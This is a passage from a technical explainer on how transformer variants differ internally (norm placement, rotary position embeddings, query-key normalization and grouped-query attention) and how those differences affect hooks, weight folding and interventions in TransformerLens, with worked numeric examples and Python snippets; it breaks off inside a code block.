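GPT-J has one LayerNorm per block and sends its output to both attention and the MLP, so $N_1$ and $N_2$ in the table are the same function. GPT-NeoX has two LayerNorms that both take $x$ as input, but each has its own γ and β, so attention and the MLP receive differently scaled copies of the same stream.

A reimplementation can treat GPT-J as a special case of GPT-NeoX by copying its single layer norm's γ and β into both ln1 and ln2. This leaves the predictions unchanged and lets weight processing fold each copy into the matrices that follow it, but it changes the effect of some interventions. An edit to the output of ln1 now reaches only attention, whereas in the original model code the same edit also reaches the MLP, because both take the same tensor as input.

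Attention and the MLP also share one norm in Cohere's and CodeGen's blocks, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. According to the same page, Falcon's code adds the attention output to the MLP output in place. This overwrites the MLP output in memory, which conflicts with hooks that record gradients there. TransformerBridge therefore replaces that line with an addition that creates a new tensor.

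### Norms on a layer's output

Hugging Face's names for norms don't reliably show where the norms sit. In vLLM, an inference engine, the code for the first OLMo model applies `post_attention_layernorm` to the residual stream after adding the attention output, so this norm is the MLP's input norm, as it is in Llama. In OLMo 2, `post_attention_layernorm` acts on the attention output before the addition. According to the code in *modular olmo2*, OLMo 2's layers are identical to OLMo's except for the type of norm and its place after attention and the MLP. Gemma 2 has four norms per block, and Cerebras's converter for it lists both a `pre_feedforward_layernorm` and a `post_feedforward_layernorm`.

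These differences are easy to miss when adding a model. The commit log of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*) shows that developers corrected the placement of OLMo 2's norms while they were still adding support for the model.

The canonical names ln1 and ln2 do not settle the matter either. As TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* explains, ln1 in OLMo 2 is the norm after attention and ln2 is the norm after the MLP. The same hook name therefore refers to different quantities:

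| Hook point | In Llama | In OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ln1.hook_in | Stream entering the block | Attention output before its norm |
| ln1.hook_out | Input to attention | What attention adds to the stream |
| ln2.hook_in | Stream after attention | MLP output before its norm |
| ln2.hook_out | Input to the MLP | What the MLP adds to the stream |

If hook_resid_mid kept its default location, ln2.hook_in, it would return the MLP's raw output in OLMo 2, which has the same shape as the true $x^{mid}$. The OLMo 2 adapter points it to mlp.hook_in, which gives the true $x^{mid}$ because no norm comes between the residual stream and the MLP. Gemma 2 and 3 have a norm before the MLP, so the default is correct for them. RecreationalMath proposed 32 tests for the OLMo 2 adapter in *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, including one that checks that the hook's location differs from the default.

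### Adding up contributions

One common use of these hooks is to split the residual stream into each layer's contribution. TransformerLens' `decompose_resid` collects the embeddings and every `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` up to a chosen layer. According to its documentation, their sum is the input to that layer. This follows from the equations above for sequential blocks with norms on the input, and it also holds for parallel blocks because the order of addition doesn't matter.

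When a norm is applied to the output of attention or the MLP, the value a hook reads depends on whether the hook comes before or after that norm. TransformerLens's TransformerBridge defaults to attn.hook_out for attention and mlp.hook_out for the MLP, which both come before the extra norm when that norm is a separate module. An adapter can override this default, and the documentation gives an example that moves hook_attn_out to ln1_post.hook_out, which comes after the norm. For Gemma 2, NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.gemma2 provider* combines a linear layer and the norm after it in one module, so a hook on that module's output would read the normalized value.

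Running the two-number block from earlier in all four layouts shows the size of the error:

| Layout | Raw attention output | Raw MLP output | True $x^{out}$ | $x$ plus the raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, norms before | (0, 6) | (6, 0) | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| Parallel | (0, 6) | (0, 0) | (1, 7) | (1, 7) |
| Norms before and after | (0, 6) | (3.83, 0) | (2.41, 2.41) | (4.83, 7) |
| Norms after only | (0, 6) | (7.07, 0) | (2.41, 2.41) | (8.07, 7) |

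In the last two rows, attention and the MLP each add a vector of length 1.41, the square root of d_model, however large their raw outputs are. The size of a raw output therefore doesn't show how much the layer contributed. Normalization divides by a different number for each layer and token, so no single factor can correct the sum of the raw outputs.

The hook's position also changes an intervention's effect. Halving attention's output before the norm has almost no effect, because the norm restores the length, while halving it after the norm halves attention's contribution.

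A researcher can find out which side a hook is on by comparing the change across a block with the sum of its two outputs:

```python
change = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"] - cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]
parts = cache["blocks.5.hook_attn_out"] + cache["blocks.5.hook_mlp_out"]
print((change - parts).abs().max())
```

If the hooks hold what the layers add, the difference is only rounding error. If the difference is large in OLMo 2, the researcher can read the contributions from ln1.hook_out and ln2.hook_out instead. The check also detects other operations between a layer and the stream. For example, IBM's Granite models multiply each layer's output by a constant before adding it. TransformerLens leaves this multiplication to Hugging Face's code.

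Moving hook_attn_out past the norm fixes this sum, but it conflicts with TransformerLens's other definition of attn_out as the sum of all head results plus the output bias, which is the raw output before any extra norm. In Gemma 2 or OLMo 2, no position for hook_attn_out satisfies both definitions.

The contributions of single heads are still recoverable for a given run. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the raw attention output at one position, including ε. Neither family has an output bias in attention, so

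$$P_1\Big(\sum_h z^h W_O^h\Big) = \sum_h \frac{z^h W_O^h}{r} \odot \gamma$$

Each term on the right is one head's contribution, and the terms add up exactly. But $r$ depends on all the heads. Suppose two heads write $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$, with γ equal to one. Then $r$ is 5 and the heads contribute $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If a researcher silences the first head, $r$ falls to 3.54 and the second head's contribution grows to $(0, 1.41)$, though its output is unchanged. Part of the effect of silencing a head in these models therefore comes from rescaling the other heads' contributions.

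### Why an output norm can't be folded away

Weight processing multiplies an input norm's γ into the next matrix. It can't do this for an output norm, because the norm's output is added to the residual stream, and multiplying γ into a later matrix would also scale the other vectors in the stream.

Folding γ backward into the layer's output matrix doesn't work either, because the norm divides the output before multiplying it by γ. For a raw output of $(1, 7)$ and γ of $(2, 1)$, the norm divides by 5 and then multiplies by γ, which gives $(0.4, 1.4)$. If the matrix already includes γ, the raw output becomes $(2, 7)$, the divisor becomes 5.15, and the result is $(0.39, 1.36)$. If both entries of γ were 2, the division would cancel the folded factor.

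The standard folding routine would cause a worse error on OLMo 2. TransformerLens's HookedTransformer stores the model's output norms as `ln1.w` and `ln2.w`, names that belong to input norms in most models. A routine that relied on these names would multiply the attention output norm's scale into the query, key and value matrices, which act on the attention input. As RecreationalMath notes, this would corrupt the weights, so the OLMo 2 adapter turns folding off.

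In Gemma 2, the norms before attention and before the MLP can still fold into the matrices that follow them, but the two output norms have to keep their γ, so analyses that work directly from the weights have to include it. For example, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* traces how attention in layer 13 connects features, which are directions that a separately trained network has found in the residual stream. For the features that attention writes to, the calculation multiplies each vector entry by entry by the output norm's weights before it goes back through the attention layer.

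## Rotary embeddings and normalized queries and keys

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding. In Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the attention heads instead rotate queries and keys, but not values, by angles that depend on the token's position. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this method, called rotary position embedding (RoPE). EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* reports that a small model reached a validation loss of 2.76 with RoPE, compared with 2.81 with learned position vectors like GPT-2's.

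### Why the score depends only on distance

Take a head with two dimensions. At position $m$ it rotates its query or key by the angle $m\theta$, where θ is a fixed speed in radians per token. The rotation matrix is

$$R_m = \begin{pmatrix} \cos m\theta & -\sin m\theta \\ \sin m\theta & \cos m\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

For queries and keys written as rows, the rotated versions are $q_i R_i^\top$ and $k_j R_j^\top$. Their dot product is

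$$(q_i R_i^\top)(k_j R_j^\top)^\top = q_i R_i^\top R_j\, k_j^\top = q_i R_{j-i}\, k_j^\top$$

The last step holds because turning forward by $j$ steps and back by $i$ steps is the same as turning by $j - i$ steps. The positions $i$ and $j$ therefore affect the score only through the distance between them.

Suppose the query and key are both $(1, 0)$ and θ is one radian per token. With the query at position 5 and the key at position 2, the rotated vectors point at angles of 5 and 2 radians. Their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, cos 3 ≈ −0.99. Positions 105 and 102 give the same score. Without rotation the score would be 1 at every distance.

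A real head has many pairs of coordinates, each with its own speed. If $d$ is the number of rotated dimensions and $b$ is a constant called the base, pair $p$ turns at

$$\theta_p = b^{-2p/d}, \qquad p = 0, 1, \ldots, d/2 - 1$$

Su and colleagues set $b$ to 10,000. In a head with 64 dimensions, the fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest about every 47,000. They also derive an upper bound on the score that falls as distance grows, but the score itself can still rise. In the two-dimensional example, it rises from −0.99 at distance 3 to 0.96 at distance 6.

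### Which coordinates rotate together

A reimplementation has to match the original model on several choices that the formula does not specify. The table lists the HookedTransformer settings for these choices, as they appear in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026).

| Setting | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| rotary_adjacent_pairs | Which two coordinates form a pair | True for GPT-J, False for GPT-NeoX |
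| rotary_dim | How many dimensions of each head rotate | 64 of 256 |
| rotary_base | The base $b$ | 10,000 by default |
| rotary_base_local | A separate base for local layers | 10,000 in Gemma 3 |
| rotary_scaling_factor | An equal slowdown of all pairs in global layers | 8 in Gemma 3 4B |
| use_NTK_by_parts_rope | A slowdown of the slow pairs only | Llama 3.1 |
| use_yarn_rope | A similar slowdown, with an option to rescale scores | Models extended to longer contexts |

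GPT-J pairs adjacent coordinates (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on). GPT-NeoX pairs each coordinate in the first half of the rotated dimensions with the corresponding one in the second half, so with 64 dimensions it pairs 0 with 32, 1 with 33, and so on. In a comment in TransformerLens, a developer calls the reason for the difference "inexplicable", since the two should be equivalent. Other libraries also need a setting to choose between the two pairings. It is called `is_neox_style` in EasyDeL's rotary embedding and `rope_interleave` in some Hugging Face configurations.

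The two conventions are equivalent in the sense that reordering the weights converts one into the other. These lines convert a fully rotated head from adjacent pairs to split halves:

```python
W_Q = einops.rearrange(W_Q, "n m (p c) -> n m (c p)", c=2)
W_K = einops.rearrange(W_K, "n m (p c) -> n m (c p)", c=2)
```

Reordering both vectors in the same way doesn't change their dot product, so every score stays the same. Any query and key biases need the same reordering, but the value and output matrices do not. Hugging Face's conversion script for Llama contains such a permutation, as a user points out in the forum thread *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?*, so its Llama code can use split halves.

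Using the wrong convention without reordering the weights gives wrong scores. In a head with four dimensions and a base of 10,000, the two pairs turn at 1 and 0.01 radians per token. Suppose the query and key are both $(1, 1, 0, 0)$. With adjacent pairs, both nonzero coordinates turn at the fast speed, and the score at distance 3 is 2 cos 3 ≈ −1.98. With split halves, the second turns at the slow speed, and the score is cos 3 + cos 0.03 ≈ 0.01. At distance 0 both conventions give 2, so a test on a one-token prompt would not detect the mistake.

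The convention also matters to a researcher who edits individual coordinates. With 64 rotated dimensions, the slowest-rotating pair is coordinates 62 and 63 in GPT-J's convention but 31 and 63 in GPT-NeoX's.

Some models rotate only part of each head. If rotary_dim is 64 and d_head is 256, HookedTransformer rotates the first 64 coordinates and leaves the other 192 unchanged. The unrotated coordinates contribute to the score in the same way at every distance, as in GPT-2. rotary_dim also replaces $d$ in the formula for θ, so a wrong value changes the rotation speeds as well as the number of rotated coordinates.

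### How fast each pair rotates

A larger base slows every pair except the first. In a 64-dimensional head, raising the base from 10,000 to 500,000 lengthens the slowest pair's full rotation from 47,000 tokens to about 2.1 million. The default in Meta's Llama Stack code is 500,000, according to *fix*, a commit in a copy of that repository. The same code has a setting that omits position encoding from some layers. HookedTransformer's attention class has no such setting and rotates queries and keys in every layer of a rotary model.

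Llama 3.1 slows some pairs more than others. The method comes from *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023), a paper on running a model on texts longer than those it trained on. A slow pair may never complete a turn within the training length, so longer texts produce angles the model has never seen. Dividing that pair's speed by the extension factor keeps its angles within the range seen in training. Fast pairs have already gone through every angle many times, and they help the model tell nearby tokens apart, so the method leaves their speeds unchanged.

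Let $L$ be the original context length, $s$ the scale, and $\lambda_p = 2\pi/\theta_p$ the number of tokens in one turn of pair $p$. The pair completes $r_p = L/\lambda_p$ turns over the original context. With a lower limit α and an upper limit β on the number of turns, the new speed is

$$\theta_p' = (1 - \gamma_p)\,\frac{\theta_p}{s} + \gamma_p\, \theta_p, \qquad \gamma_p = \min\!\left(1, \max\!\left(0, \frac{r_p - \alpha}{\beta - \alpha}\right)\right)$$

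Here $\gamma_p$ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the γ of a norm. Suppose $L$ is 8,192, $s$ is 8, α is 1 and β is 4. A pair that takes more than 8,192 tokens per turn slows down by a factor of 8, and one that takes fewer than 2,048 keeps its speed. A pair that takes 4,096 tokens per turn completes two turns in 8,192 tokens, so its weight is 1/3 and its new speed is 5/12 of the old one. NVIDIA's *rope utils* implements the same three bands for Llama 3.

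YaRN combines this idea with a change to the attention scores. Peng and colleagues found that longer contexts work better if the model multiplies the scores by a constant before the softmax. They do this by multiplying the rotated queries and keys each by $0.1 \ln s + 1$. When the scale $s$ is 8, this factor is 1.21, so the scores become 1.46 times as large. TransformerLens builds the factor into its tables of sines and cosines, so the queries it returns after rotation are longer than those before, although a pure rotation would preserve their length.

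YaRN's published formula, given above, increases the weight linearly with the number of turns, while TransformerLens, following Hugging Face's code, changes it in equal steps from one pair to the next. They differ most between the limits. With limits of 1 and 32 turns, for example, the pair whose index is halfway between the limits completes about 5.7 turns. The formula gives its original speed a weight of 0.15, and the code gives it a weight of about 0.5. Someone who reimplemented such a model from the paper alone would get its rotation speeds wrong.

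Gemma 3 uses two sets of rotation speeds. Its local layers, which attend only to a window of recent tokens, use a base of 10,000, while its global layers use a base of one million. The 4B model also divides every speed in the global layers by 8.

### Wrong speeds in TransformerLens

A wrong base or a missing slowdown doesn't change any tensor's shape, so the model still loads and runs. TransformerLens has had to correct this kind of error for Llama. Version 2.8.0 added configurations for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Version 2.8.1 added the frequency-dependent slowdown and, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*, "set correct rotary base for Llama-3.1 series". Researchers who ran these models in 2.8.0 were therefore studying models with the wrong rotation speeds. Version 2.15.1 contained another correction, "Fix LLama RoPE". The release notes describe it as minor but don't give its cause or the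 affected models, so researchers would have to rerun older Llama experiments to find out whether the results changed.

The May 2026 source code has a further problem, which affects Gemma 3. HookedTransformer computes each layer's sines and cosines in advance, up to a preset context length. If a prompt is longer, `_extend_rotary_embeddings` computes a larger table, but it always uses `rotary_base`, even in local layers whose original table used `rotary_base_local`.

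In Gemma 3, the local layers would then rotate with a base of one million instead of 10,000. The pair halfway through the list would rotate at 0.001 radians per token instead of 0.01, so its angle at a distance of 100 tokens would be 0.1 radians instead of 1. The new table replaces the whole old table, so early positions in the long prompt get the wrong angles too. It also stays in place until the user reloads the model, so a short prompt could give different results before and after the long one.

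The automated tests measured on that coverage page would not have found this error because they never ran the routine. They also never ran the code for rotating adjacent pairs, Llama 3.1's frequency scaling, YaRN or a separate rotary base for local attention layers.

Errors in the slowest-rotating pairs may be especially hard to detect from a model's outputs. In *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, Oka, Saito and colleagues found a band of rotary dimensions with unusually large values in several models. Removing the rotation from dimensions that rotate more slowly than that band had little effect on performance.

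According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention* module, TransformerBridge calls the Hugging Face model's rotary component for the sines and cosines, including Gemma 3's two sets, so it doesn't need its own copy of these formulas. It then computes attention step by step in its own code so that the hook points are in the right places.

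### Reading queries before and after rotation

Both HookedTransformer and TransformerBridge provide hook_q and hook_k directly after the projection, and hook_rot_q and hook_rot_k after the rotation. To reproduce GPT-2's attention scores, a script multiplies the values from hook_q and hook_k. In a rotary model it has to use the later pair. For head 7 in block 5 of a Pythia model with 64 dimensions per head, the calculation is

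```python
q = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_q"][0, :, 7]
k = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_rot_k"][0, :, 7]
scores = q @ k.T / 64**0.5
```

The result matches hook_attn_scores wherever the query may attend to the key.

The later hooks, `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, don't exist in every model. GPT-2 lacks them because it has no rotation. CodeGen rotates its queries and keys, but the list of hooks in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.codegen_attention` module doesn't include either one.

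The choice of hook matters for activation patching when the source and target tokens are at different positions. In the earlier example of a head with two dimensions, a researcher might copy a query from position 5 in one prompt to position 9 in another, where the key of interest is at position 2. Copying at hook_q transfers only the query's content. The model then rotates the query for position 9, so the score is cos 7 = 0.75. Copying at hook_rot_q also transfers the rotation for position 5, so the score is cos 3 = −0.99.

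GPT-2 doesn't offer this choice, because a query at hook_q already contains position information. A script that patches hook_q runs on both GPT-2 and Llama but tests different things, because the patch carries over the query's original position in GPT-2, while in Llama it carries over only any position information that earlier layers have written into the residual stream.

The hooks also differ during text generation. Models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. HookedTransformer stores the keys before rotation and rotates all of them again at every step. Generating 1,000 tokens one by one from a single token therefore takes about 500,000 key rotations per key head, instead of the 1,000 needed if the cache held rotated keys. Peng and colleagues note that a method called dynamic scaling requires storing unrotated keys, because its rotation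 speeds change as the text grows. HookedTransformer's speeds are meant to stay fixed, so it does not need unrotated keys for this reason.

With this design, hook_k receives only the new token's key at each step, while hook_rot_k receives the keys of all tokens so far. An edit at hook_k goes into the key-value cache and affects every later step. An edit at hook_rot_k affects only the current step, so a researcher must reapply it at each step to make it last.

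### One QK circuit for each distance

Leaving out biases, GPT-2's attention score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i\, W_Q W_K^\top\, \hat{x}_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

The product $W_Q W_K^\top$ is the head's QK circuit. It is one fixed matrix, so a researcher can study which kinds of tokens attend to each other without running the model. With rotation, the matrix in the middle becomes

$$W_Q\, R_{j-i}\, W_K^\top$$

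This is a different matrix for each distance, up to 2,048 of them per head for a context of 2,048 tokens. (The corresponding equation in RoFormer lacks a transpose on the query matrix, which *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* includes.)

TransformerLens's attention class has a `QK` property that multiplies $W_Q$ by $W_K^\top$ regardless of the position encoding. In a rotary model, the result is the circuit for distance 0, which describes how a token attends to itself. For the two-dimensional head with identical queries and keys, this circuit gives a score of 1, although the head's score at distance 3 is −0.99. A weight analysis written for GPT-2 would therefore run on Llama but could get even the sign of a score wrong.

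The many matrices are closely related. Write $\delta = i - j$ for the distance, and $(q_1, q_2)$ and $(k_1, k_2)$ for one pair's coordinates before rotation. That pair contributes

$$(q_1 k_1 + q_2 k_2)\cos \delta\theta_p + (q_1 k_2 - q_2 k_1)\sin \delta\theta_p$$

The expressions in parentheses do not depend on distance, and each corresponds to a fixed matrix acting on the residual stream. For a head with 32 rotating pairs, 64 such matrices therefore describe the scores at every distance. For pairs that turn very slowly, the cosine stays near 1 and the sine near 0 over short distances, so their part of the distance-0 circuit is still a good approximation of their contribution to the score at those distances.

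Another approach keeps one matrix and moves the rotation into the token vectors. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* defines, for a query at position $i$, the matrix

$$M_i = W_Q\, R_i\, W_Q^{\dagger}$$

where $W_Q^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which satisfies $W_Q^\dagger W_Q = I$ if the columns of $W_Q$ are linearly independent. Multiplying the query-side vector by $M_i$ before the fixed circuit has the same effect as rotating the query after projection. A similar matrix handles the key. The score is exact, and one decomposition of the circuit serves every distance. But each token's vector now depends on its position, so the fixed matrix alone still doesn't determine where a head attends. The method also requires that inverting the projections doesn't greatly amplify errors. The ratio of largest to smallest singular value was below 1,000 in the three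 models checked, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

The problem is smaller for a single prompt, because the distances are known. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query token's residual stream and one in the key token's. They describe the method for attention without rotation, but note that it can be extended to rotary embeddings, which make the linear maps depend on position. In a rotary model, a researcher would use $W_Q R_{j-i} W_K^\top$ for the two positions. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt" with "Sally". The features explain why the model attends to an aunt's name, but Kamath and colleagues leave the influence of position, such as a preference for the most recent name, to later work.

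### Normalized queries and keys

Some rotary models also apply RMSNorm to queries and keys between projection and rotation. Qwen3 does this separately for each head, with one scale vector γ for queries and another for keys. If both scale vectors are all ones, every normalized query and key has a length of about √d_head. An attention score, which is their dot product divided by √d_head, then cannot exceed √d_head, or about 11.3 for a head with 128 dimensions.

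The norm has to come before the rotation for position to affect attention scores only through the distance between tokens. The order matters because γ can scale the two coordinates of a pair differently. Dividing by the root mean square gives the same result before or after the rotation, since rotation preserves length.

Without this norm, and with the divisor of the block's input norm held constant, the score is bilinear in the residual stream. So if the query side is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the scores each part would produce alone, and the same holds for the key side. Feature-by-feature analyses such as Kamath and colleagues' depend on this property.

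When queries are normalized, each part's contribution to the dot product depends on the other parts. Take a query $(3, 4)$ made of two parts, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and a key $(1, 1)$, with γ equal to one and no rotation. The unnormalized dot product is 7, of which the parts contribute 3 and 4. Normalization divides the query by its root mean square, 3.54, so the dot product becomes 1.98 and the contributions become 0.85 and 1.13. If a researcher removes the second part, the divisor falls to 2.12, and the dot product is 1.41 rather than the 0.85 that the first part contributed before.

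Treating the divisor as a constant makes it possible again to split the score exactly into parts on a given prompt, but the split doesn't predict what happens when a part is removed. Kamath and colleagues recommend the same kind of linearization for norms applied before the projections. In Qwen3, the division in the block's input norm multiplies the whole query by one number, and the query norm cancels that number if the projection has no bias. Apart from the effect of ε, only the query norm's divisor remains.

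In HookedTransformer, hook_q and hook_k come before these norms. Doubling a head's queries at hook_q doubles its attention scores in Pythia but has almost no effect in Qwen3, where the norm restores the original length. Doubling them at hook_rot_q doubles the scores in both.

OLMo 2 joins the queries of all heads into one vector and normalizes that, then does the same for the keys.

| | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
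|---|---|---|
| Values that determine the divisor | One head's query | The queries of all heads |
| Scale vector γ | One, shared by all heads | Separate entries for each head |
| Editing one head's query at hook_q | Changes that head's scores | Changes the scores of every head in the layer |

Suppose a layer has two heads with queries $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The root mean square of the four numbers is 2.83, so the first head's normalized query is $(1.41, 0)$. If a researcher sets the second head's query to zero, the root mean square falls to 2 and the first head's normalized query becomes $(2, 0)$, which scales up all of the first head's scores by 41%.

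## Grouped-query and latent attention

Every head in GPT-2 has its own query, key and value matrices. This slows text generation, because at each step the model has to read every head's keys and values for all earlier tokens from memory. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. This is ordinary attention if every query head has its own group, and multi-query attention, which GPTBigCode uses, if there is only one group.

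Ainslie and colleagues tested grouped-query attention on Google's T5 XXL model. They converted the model by averaging the key and value matrices within each group, then trained it for another 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average benchmark score went from 47.2 to 47.1. A single group was slightly faster (0.24 seconds) but scored 46.6.

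### Which query heads share a key

Let $H$ be the number of query heads and $G$ the number of key-value heads, both counted from zero. Query head $h$ uses key-value head

$$g(h) = \left\lfloor \frac{h}{H/G} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so $g(h)$ is $h/4$ rounded down. Query heads 0 to 3 use key-value head 0, heads 4 to 7 use key-value head 1, and so on. Leaving out the rotation for position, the attention formulas become

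$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^{g(h)}}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, v_j^{g(h)}$$

Heads 4 to 7 can still attend to different tokens because each has its own queries. But if two of them attend to the same token, they retrieve the same value vector and differ only in how their output matrices transform it.

Llama 3 8B has 8 key-value heads with 128 dimensions each, so it stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. With 32 key-value heads, it would store 8,192. For 8,192 tokens across 32 layers, at two bytes per number, the key-value cache takes 1 GiB instead of 4 GiB.

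Most code computes attention by first repeating each key and value head four times, so that there are 32 of each. A comment in Hugging Face's *[hotfix] update gqa impl* describes the Llama routine as equivalent to PyTorch's `repeat_interleave`, which orders the copies 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, and so on, matching the formula above. PyTorch's plain `repeat` would order them 0, 1, 2, …, 7, 0, 1, and so on. The result would have the right shape, but query head 1 would read key-value head 1 instead of 0.

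### Eight stored matrices, thirty-two in the interface

HookedTransformer stores one key matrix and one value matrix per key-value head, but provides one of each per query head, as in the canonical layout. In Llama 3 8B, where d_model is 4,096, the stored keys `_W_K` have 8 × 4,096 × 128, or about 4.2 million, parameters per layer. `W_K`, without the leading underscore, is a property, which is a function that Python runs whenever a script reads that name. According to the source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026), this property repeats each stored matrix and returns a tensor with 32 heads, or 16.8 million numbers in this model. Storing the repeated keys and values permanently in all 32 layers would add about 805 million parameters to a model of 8 billion.

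Scripts that read the weights therefore work as they do on GPT-2. Scripts that edit them may not:

```python
with torch.no_grad():
    model.blocks[5].attn.W_V[7] = 0
```

In GPT-2, setting `W_V[7]` to zero removes the values of head 7. In Llama 3, `W_V` is a property that returns a copy, so the same assignment leaves the model unchanged and raises no error. Setting `_W_V[1]` to zero does change the model, but it removes the values of heads 4 to 7 together. To silence head 7 alone, a researcher can set `W_O[7]` to zero, because each query head has its own output matrix.

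The activations have a similar split. For Llama 3 8B, HookedTransformer by default computes 8 keys and 8 values per token, passes them through `hook_k` and `hook_v`, and repeats them only when it calculates the scores and the averaged values. With `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, a setting added in version 2.6.0, the model instead multiplies its input by the 32-head `W_K` and `W_V`, so each query head has its own copy of the key and value at the hook points. The table gives the shapes for a single ten-token prompt.

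| Hook point | Default | With ungrouping |
|---|---|---|
| hook_q | 1, 10, 32, 128 | 1, 10, 32, 128 |
| hook_k, hook_rot_k | 1, 10, 8, 128 | 1, 10, 32, 128 |
| hook_v | 1, 10, 8, 128 | 1, 10, 32, 128 |
| hook_attn_scores, hook_pattern | 1, 32, 10, 10 | 1, 32, 10, 10 |
| hook_z | 1, 10, 32, 128 | 1, 10, 32, 128 |

Ungrouping leaves the model's output unchanged apart from rounding, but the key and value projections take four times as much computation. It also conflicts with query-key normalization that treats the keys of all heads as one vector, as OLMo 3 does. The scale vector in OLMo 3 is sized for the stored key-value heads. If the model shares these heads, ungrouping makes the key vector longer than the scale vector, and the run stops with a shape error.

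### Editing a shared key or value

Suppose a script written for GPT-2 sets `k[:, :, 7, :]` to zero at `hook_k`. On Llama 3 the script runs, but index 7 selects key-value head 7, which query heads 28 to 31 share. Query head 7 uses key-value head 1, so it is unaffected. A loop over all 32 heads would expose the mismatch by crashing at index 8.

With the correct index, an edit at hook_k or hook_v still changes four query heads. Whether that is a problem depends on the question. To find out what key-value head 1 does in the model, a researcher should edit the shared vector. To find out whether head 7 in particular relies on a certain token, the edit has to be specific to head 7:

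| Aim | Where to edit |
|---|---|
| Change a token's key for heads 4 to 7 | hook_k, index 1 |
| Change a token's key for head 7 only | hook_k with ungrouping, index 7 |
| Change how much head 7 attends to a token | hook_attn_scores, index 7 |
| Remove a token's value from head 7 only | hook_v with ungrouping, index 7 |
| Silence head 7 | hook_z, index 7 |

For the fourth aim, a researcher can also leave the heads grouped and set the token's entry in head 7's pattern to zero without rescaling the other entries. Both edits remove the same term from the sum for $z$.

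An ungrouped edit puts the layer in a state that the original model can't reach, since head 7 now uses a different key from heads 4 to 6. It tests the shared key's effect through one head, while a grouped edit tests its effect through all four. Making the same edit separately for heads 4, 5, 6 and 7 produces four changes in the attention output, which add up to exactly the change from one grouped edit. The effects on the logits may not add up in this way, because later layers are nonlinear.

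Gradients follow the same pattern. If $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j^{g}} = \sum_{h:\, g(h) = g} \frac{\partial L}{\partial k_j^{(h)}}$$

where $k_j^{(h)}$ is the copy that query head $h$ uses. This matters for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention by multiplying the gradient by the change in the activation. Suppose that, for one coordinate of a key, the gradients through heads 4 to 7 are 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and −0.1. For a change of 1, the grouped estimate is 0.1, so the key looks unimportant. The ungrouped estimates show two strong effects that nearly cancel.

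The setting also changes the number of components to rank. If a study counts each query, key and value head as a component, a layer of Llama 3 8B has 48 by default and 96 with ungrouping. A result such as "5% of components explain the behavior" is therefore hard to compare between papers unless they report the setting.

Ungrouping doesn't separate the weights, because `W_K` is still a repetition of `_W_K`, and the gradients from all four copies flow back to the one stored matrix. If a reimplementation loaded Llama 3 into an ordinary attention class with 32 independent key matrices, its predictions would match only until training began. After one step of gradient descent, each copy would have moved according to its own gradient, and the four heads in each group would no longer share a key matrix.

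### One head's circuits when the value matrix is shared

The OV circuit of a head is the product of its value and output matrices, and it describes what the head writes to the stream when it attends to a given token. With shared values it becomes

$$W_{OV}^h = W_V^{g(h)}\, W_O^h$$

The OV matrix is well defined for each of the 32 query heads, and HookedTransformer's `OV` property computes it correctly because it uses the repeated `W_V`. Folding the value biases into the output bias also works, using $b_V^{g(h)}$ in place of $b_V^h$.

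The circuits within a group are not independent, though, because heads 4 to 7 all read the stream through the same value matrix. If that matrix maps a direction to zero, none of the four can copy information from it. Similar OV circuits in heads 4 and 5 may therefore result from the shared matrix rather than from anything the two heads learned separately. In Llama 3 8B, the 8 value matrices of a layer together read at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions at any one token. With 32 separate value heads, the layer could read all of them.

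Sharing also rules out the optional step that replaces each head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ with factors from a singular value decomposition. The decomposition generally produces a different value matrix for each of heads 4 to 7, but `_W_V` can store only one for all four.

TransformerBridge defines these properties differently. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module*, its `W_K` and `W_V` have one entry per key-value head, so for Llama 3 8B they have 8 entries where HookedTransformer's have 32. The expression `W_V[7] @ W_O[7]` runs in both systems. In HookedTransformer it is the OV circuit of head 7. In TransformerBridge it combines the output matrix of head 7 with the value matrix of heads 28 to 31, a product that the model never uses. Repeating the values first restores the older behavior:

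```python
W_V = attn.W_V.repeat_interleave(4, dim=0)
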